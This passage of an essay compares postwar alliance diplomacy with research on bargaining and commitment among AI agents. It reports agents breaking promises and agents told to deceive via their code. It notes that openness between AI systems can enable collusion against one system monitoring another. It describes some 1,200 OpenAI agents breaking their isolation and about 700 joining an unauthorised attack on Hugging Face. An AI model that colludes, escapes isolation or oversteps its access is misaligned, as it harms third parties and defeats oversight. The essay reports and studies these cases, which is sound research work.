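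It may be unclear which AI system made a promise. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, works with other companies' systems, and ends up involved in a crime that no one can trace. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen, and systems that start out identical may come to pursue competing goals. To address this, they propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems. They expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a mistake could mean losing the company's money and computing power. If they are right, systems with different goals will be reluctant to put their resources under joint control.

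Reputation, which often replaces formal guarantees among people, has similar limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a record of each agent's past conduct, but warns that an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity unless identities are permanent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent's promise may not commit it to anything. Companies can keep a stable name, and governments can hardly avoid one, so in 1945 Stalin knew that the United States had failed to ratify its promise to France.

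### Partners who grow at different speeds

Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) studies a partnership in which one side's abilities keep growing. The paper is about humans and AI, but its central condition also fits two AI systems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the weaker partner needs a quarter of the joint resources to be as well off as it was alone. Giving up that quarter leaves the stronger partner with 75 per cent of what it could produce if it kept everything and the weaker partner still helped. If the stronger partner could produce only 60 per cent of that maximum without help, it gains by sharing. Once it can produce 80 per cent without help, it does better by keeping everything.

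The weaker partner may still have leverage if it can do enough damage when talks fail, but a given amount of damage matters less as the stronger side's output grows. Mohseni adds that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. A weaker partner could therefore sign a peaceful agreement and still be worse off than if the two had never met.

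He also draws on biology, where partnerships between species often break down when one no longer needs the other. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are a lasting exception. They came from separate organisms, but most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. This is closer to a merger than to an alliance.

Mohseni notes one counter-argument, from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. A strong AI system might likewise leave a former ally alone. This is plausible if they want different things, but less so if they need the same land, energy or computing power.

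### Committing first

Binding promises can also make matters worse. Suppose one system moves first and publishes a program that accepts only the lopsided deal described above, with 4 for itself and 1.5 for its partner. The partner can take 1.5 or refuse and get 1, so it accepts. Each system therefore gains by publishing its demand first. If both publish at the same moment, the demands clash and both get 1. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race, a name they take from Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about it in 2019. A system in such a race has a reason to commit before it has understood the situation.

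Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit "dual-use" because it strengthens threats as well as promises. Criminals who lock a victim's files would earn more if they could prove they would unlock them after payment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter to ensure nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both men aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

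Connally made the same kind of take-it-or-leave-it demand at San Francisco when he tore up a copy of the Charter. If the small states could have read the American position as code, they could have called a bluff, but reading a real threat would only have made it more effective.

Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the commitments that AI systems may make, keeping people involved, and designing systems that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They acknowledge that some promises are believable only because nobody can step in. It is hard for an AI system to make a promise that its partner fully trusts if its developer can step in to correct mistaken promises.

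### After the common opponent

The wartime alliance lost its main purpose when Germany surrendered. An AI coalition formed to beat an opponent would likewise lose its main purpose when it won, and its members could foresee this. Suppose two systems can together defeat a third and win resources worth 10, which they agree to share equally. While the opponent survives, each has 4. After the victory, the stronger partner could attack the weaker one with an 80 per cent chance of taking everything, but each would lose 1 in the fight, whoever won.

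| Situation | Stronger partner | Weaker partner |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the opponent alone | 4 | 4 |
| They win and keep the agreement | 5 | 5 |
| They win and then fight each other | 7 | 1 |
| They win and renegotiate to avoid the fight | At least 7 | At most 3 |

The weaker partner would accept 5, but it can see that the stronger one will ask for at least 7 once the opponent is gone. That would leave the weaker partner with at most 3, less than the 4 it has now, so it refuses to join. If it is forced to join, it can hold back some of its strength or leave the opponent only partly defeated, because a surviving threat keeps partners together, as in Jervis's account of 1815.

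Proponents of program equilibrium could reasonably reply that the partners could write the equal division into their programs before the war, or merge with equal weights, so that neither could reopen the question. This would solve the problem if the code were real and nobody could change it. But in this example the stronger partner would get 5 for honesty, 7 for a faked program that passed inspection, and 4 if the weaker partner caught the fake and stayed out. The weaker partner would have to catch at least two fakes in three to remove the incentive to fake, and the stronger partner is probably the better faker of the two.

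### The same devices in 1945–1947

Some of the failures of those years would have been easier for parties that could bind themselves in these ways.

| Failure | Device that bears on it | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The West wanted Germany's zone boundaries open before it discussed deliveries, and Moscow wanted the deliveries settled first | Conditional programs, or goods in an Airlock | Both steps take effect together, so neither side has to trust the other to follow |
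| Lozovsky expected Germany to rearm with American help in spite of Byrnes's treaty | Code that others can read and nobody can rewrite | He could check what the United States would do if Germany rearmed |
| The 1947 treaties let Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania avoid arbitration by not naming a member | An automatic default, like the Airlock's refund | Silence no longer stops the case, although someone still has to enforce the ruling |
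| The wartime allies drifted apart after Germany's defeat | A merger, or a division of the gains fixed in advance | No partner can reopen the terms after the victory |

Open code would also have put the negotiators at a bargaining disadvantage. If Byrnes had been able to read Stalin's cable on Trieste, he would have gone straight to the last of its three positions. A government or an AI system that reveals everything about itself also reveals the worst deal it will accept. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a partial remedy, in which an agent proves one fact, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing its balance. This kind of proof would have suited the quarrel over Molotov's reparations figures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes connecting AI agents to tools people already use, such as escrow and legal contracts.

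None of this would have given Stalin a reason to want Byrnes's treaty in September 1945, since a guarantee he could verify would only have confirmed that the Americans meant to stay in Europe. But if Byrnes could have read Stalin's intentions as one program can read another's code, he might at least have learned immediately that Stalin didn't want the treaty, and the ministers might have avoided two years of discussing it.

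Tennenholtz's theorem has the same limit. Programs can hold a player to any bargain, provided it is at least as good for that player as the worst outcome the others could force on it. In Germany that minimum was high because each side already held its own zone. Merging would have been no easier, since each side feared a united Germany that leaned the other way. Dai's two systems had a similar problem, because each needed more than half of the material.

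The devices also bind only those who accept them. A great power could refuse to submit a program, or submit one that left it free to withdraw. A merged system has no members who can withdraw, but a party that can keep what it holds by doing nothing has little reason to give up its army for a merger.

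## What AI agents have done when they had to cooperate

For years researchers have tested AI agents in games where they must bargain, vote or keep promises. In the studies from 2025 and 2026, most of these agents run on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The games are small and short, but some include tools that the governments of 1947 lacked, such as contracts that execute automatically and strategies that a partner can read in advance.

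### Contracts on a four-by-four board

In July 2026 Wyse and colleagues published CT-Bench, a game for two agents on a board of sixteen squares. Both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a red square uses up a red chip and entering a blue square uses up a blue chip, but one player starts with fourteen red chips and the other with fourteen blue. Each also has two green chips and needs one to enter the goal square. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own score and gains nothing by beating the other.

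On 20 of the 80 boards both players can finish alone, and on another 20 each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40 only the red player can finish alone. In the main version of the game, players cannot hand over chips. They can only promise to spend them on some of the other's later moves, and they can break the promise when the move comes.

Some pairs could also negotiate a contract before the first move. Wyse and colleagues compared three designs:

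1. **Coded contract.** The players agree which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf. A separate language model writes the terms in a form the game can execute, both players approve them, and the game collects each payment. A player who cannot pay scores zero.
2. **Plain-language contract.** The players hold the same negotiation, but nobody turns the result into code. At each turn a judging model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
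3. **Points contract.** Each player promises the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal, and the game transfers the points at the end.

Six models from four companies played, each against a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played every board five times and the others played each board once. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | No contract | Coded | Plain language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
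| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Both players reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Promises to pay for a move that the player then broke | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Red-advantage boards where both beat what they could get alone | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |

The coded contract raised cooperation most but hardly made the agents more reliable. They broke almost as large a share of their informal promises as before, and did better because they made 38 per cent fewer promises. Models also varied widely. Without a contract, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent of its promises and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94 per cent, though some players broke promises only because they had run out of chips.

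The plain-language contract made results worse on boards where the players depended on each other. Both players reached the goal 46 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, too few to explain the result. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the agents still had to make further deals. Agents with plain-language contracts made fewer of these deals and usually cited the contract when they turned down an offer, which suggests that an agreement that settles most of a problem can be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete.

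The agents did worst on the boards where red had the advantage. Red can finish alone in six moves, with ten chips left and a score of 70. If red uses its own chips for one of blue's moves and gets nothing in return, red ends with 65 and blue with 75, so red should refuse. If blue promises 10 points in return, red gets 75 and blue 65, and both are better off than without a deal. Such deals were available on all 40 boards, but no model found one without a contract, and they were rare even with points contracts. Coded contracts raised blue's score by 68 per cent and left red's about the same, perhaps because the models tended to split the squares evenly whatever their positions.

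Wyse and colleagues also found signs that players may break promises once they no longer need their partners. On boards where one player controls the squares next to the goal, that player broke 30 per cent of its promises without a contract. It broke 21 per cent with a points contract, which could give it a stake in its partner reaching the goal.

Knowing more about the other side helped the stronger player. On boards that favoured the red player, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips, position and best route, and 5.1 points when they could not. Byrnes would have had the same advantage if he had read Stalin's cable on Trieste.

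In another version of the game, the agents swapped chips immediately, without a contract, and both did better than they could alone on 20 per cent of the red-advantage boards. When they promised to hand over chips later instead, the figure was zero. The simultaneous withdrawal of American and Soviet troops from Czechoslovakia in 1945 fits this pattern.

These results come from models released in 2025 that played copies of themselves in games they never repeated. The game also enforced the contracts, so no player in CT-Bench could defeat one by not answering, as Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania could with the arbitration clauses of their peace treaties.

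### Agents that read each other's code

Checking a partner's program in advance is only useful to an agent that can understand it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. They asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time after they also scrambled every other name in the code.

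That would be accurate enough to deter a faker in the one-round example, where inspection only has to catch half the fakes. But the library's strategies were not written to fool a reader, and one that was should be harder to judge.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running the Chinese model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Ten times, the agents read the code and the results and wrote new programs. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other player two points. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

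The agents told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead the opponent, according to the language model that classified the programs. They moderately exploited the honest agents but did not clearly outscore their opponents overall. All three types of agent scored best against honest agents.

The researchers next simulated a population in which the types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceivers were each stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

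The programs relied less on reading each other's code than the theory of program equilibrium suggests. They examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents could see how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies close to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated interaction, which governments have always had.

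Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write each player's program in response to its partner's code, in games where the partners shared the rewards. In three simple games the agents found the best joint result almost at once, including one where the best choice gave each player 11 points and a mismatch could make each lose 30. They did much worse at gathering food on a grid, where both had to lift each item together. Their scores swung widely and fell in the later steps. Because the partners shared the rewards, neither had a reason to lie, so their poor results in the food game came from a lack of skill.

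In a real negotiation, an AI system would probably know only part of how its partner works. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using simple programs that search for proofs, as FairBot does, rather than language models. Each program receives probabilities for which program it faces. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information about the partner raised both the level of cooperation that could last and the level that a changing population settled on.

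Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and in those methods, cooperation between the two is collusion. They suggest that designers should control how much the systems can learn about each other. On this view, the kind of openness that might have helped the foreign ministers would be a risk for anyone relying on AI systems to report on one another.

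### Votes, laws and broken promises

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, has five AI agents play a game in which they share a lake for up to twelve rounds and write their own laws. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out for good when its catch and savings no longer cover that. After fishing, the agents debate and propose laws as short computer programs. A checker tries each law on a copy of the game and reports its effects, and a majority can then pass it. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member, and the game carries them out in every later round.

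Rehm ran eight models five times in each setting, with and without the power to make laws. He counted a run as a success if the community lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled someone.

| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough for five over the whole game | 5% | 5% |
| The lake shrinks until it can feed only four | 0% | 2.5% |

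Even the gain in the first row is uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons he made. In the last setting, the agents often wrote laws that could have saved the group and then voted them down. Across all the settings, 17 per cent of proposals were bills to expel a named member. Of these, 1.6 per cent passed, compared with 35 per cent of bills to limit catches. The member facing expulsion had one vote in five and no veto, so the agents deadlocked under majority rule.

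The agents were more willing to approve a loss when they could not yet see who would bear it. Rehm took one law from the game and put it to voters in different versions. Voters approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when it expelled someone at once and the preview named them, and on 55 per cent when the expulsion would come in a later round. The gap remained even when voters saw the full code and most of them described the expulsion in their own words. Similarly, the powers that signed the 1947 treaties had agreed to arbitrate disputes before anyone knew the outcome.

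Agents also voted differently when they faced expulsion themselves. One Qwen model voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill turned out to expel another member, but 3 per cent when it expelled the model itself. However, Rehm raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent by changing one sentence in the instructions, so these figures are weak evidence of any settled disposition.

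He also changed the conditions in the setting where the lake could feed only four. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15 per cent, which was not a significant gain. A common fund of 100 units, which the agents could share out only by passing a law, raised it to 27.5 per cent, and all five members survived in ten of those eleven successful runs. The fund helped the agents much as money had helped the ministers in 1946. Extended reasoning before each decision also produced a rate of 27.5 per cent, but every success involved reducing the membership.

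Rehm fixed majority voting in advance, so his agents never had to decide who should hold a veto. They also could not leave or disobey a law. Great powers can do both, which is what makes majority voting hard among them. Other work has gone less far. Rehm mentions one project whose agents vote on rules that nobody carries out and another whose elections have no practical effect. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes to test whether agents drawing on a shared pool of resources can improve their own rules, starting from a minimal set, but according to Rehm it reports no completed evaluation.

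In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the pre-1914 European powers, negotiate in private and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and a player wins by conquering most of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes language models playing the game and includes a preliminary count of the promises they broke, based on eight games per model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Promises of support or of a joint attack were broken most often. The models may have broken some promises because they forgot them, rather than deliberately.

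Two other findings fit the realists' account of alliances better. Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weaker opponents and was much more restrained against stronger ones. Models that pulled ahead increasingly classed every other player as an enemy.

### Cooperation without permission

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them later joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

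All of these agents came from one developer and shared the objective of getting a passing score on their tests. They had little to bargain over, so the incident is weak evidence of how rival systems would deal with one another. It is better evidence that similar systems with the same aim can cooperate on a large scale without a contract.

### Törnberg's case for designing institutions

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with this incident. Petter Törnberg, of the University of Amsterdam, argues that making each AI system behave well will not be enough, because the rules under which systems interact also shape what they do together. Rehm's ballots partly support this, since the same models gave very different answers to the same law depending on how the vote presented it.

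Törnberg draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, and on research into how groups reach reliable conclusions. He proposes seven principles, which he applies to scientific research by AI agents:

1. Those who benefit from a shared resource have to contribute to it. An agent that wants to publish, for example, must also review.
2. Those with authority answer for their decisions, and others can appeal against them.
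3. Different bodies handle tasks that need different kinds of judgement, such as deciding whether a finding is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. Judgements stay independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.
5. Agents earn rewards for finding errors, and conclusions stay open to correction.
6. People set the aims and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
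7. The rules themselves are experiments, which people revise when they have unintended effects.

He does not assume that rules made for people will suit AI agents. He would hold the people or organisations behind an agent responsible, because an operator can copy or replace the agent. He also expects the principles to conflict sometimes. For example, openness can help supervisors follow what agents are doing, but experiments by Duclaux and colleagues suggest it can also help the agents coordinate without permission.

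Törnberg proposes testing rules by giving matched populations of the same agents the same tasks under different rules, which historians can't do with governments. He would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they keep to the aims people set, since a rule could improve one and damage the other. He has started a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that applies several of the principles, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results.

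The sixth principle limits where his proposal applies, because it assumes that people with legitimate authority over all the agents can decide what the agents are for. A company can have that authority over the agents it runs, and perhaps a government can have it over the agents in its territory. Nobody had it over both the United States and the Soviet Union in 1947, and it is unclear who would have it over AI systems working for rival states.

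### The missing experiment

No study has yet tested a lasting agreement between capable AI systems with opposed goals whose relative power changes while the agreement is in force. In the game Diplomacy, players are rivals and their relative power changes, but they cannot make binding agreements. CT-Bench allows binding contracts, but the partners are copies of one model and nothing carries over from one game to the next.

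A closer test would pair strong systems from different developers and give them a deal that benefits one side early and the other late. Partway through, the researchers would make one system more powerful. They would also have to let that system break the deal or show its partner a program other than the one it was running, because if the game enforces the agreement, they can't learn whether the parties would have kept it.
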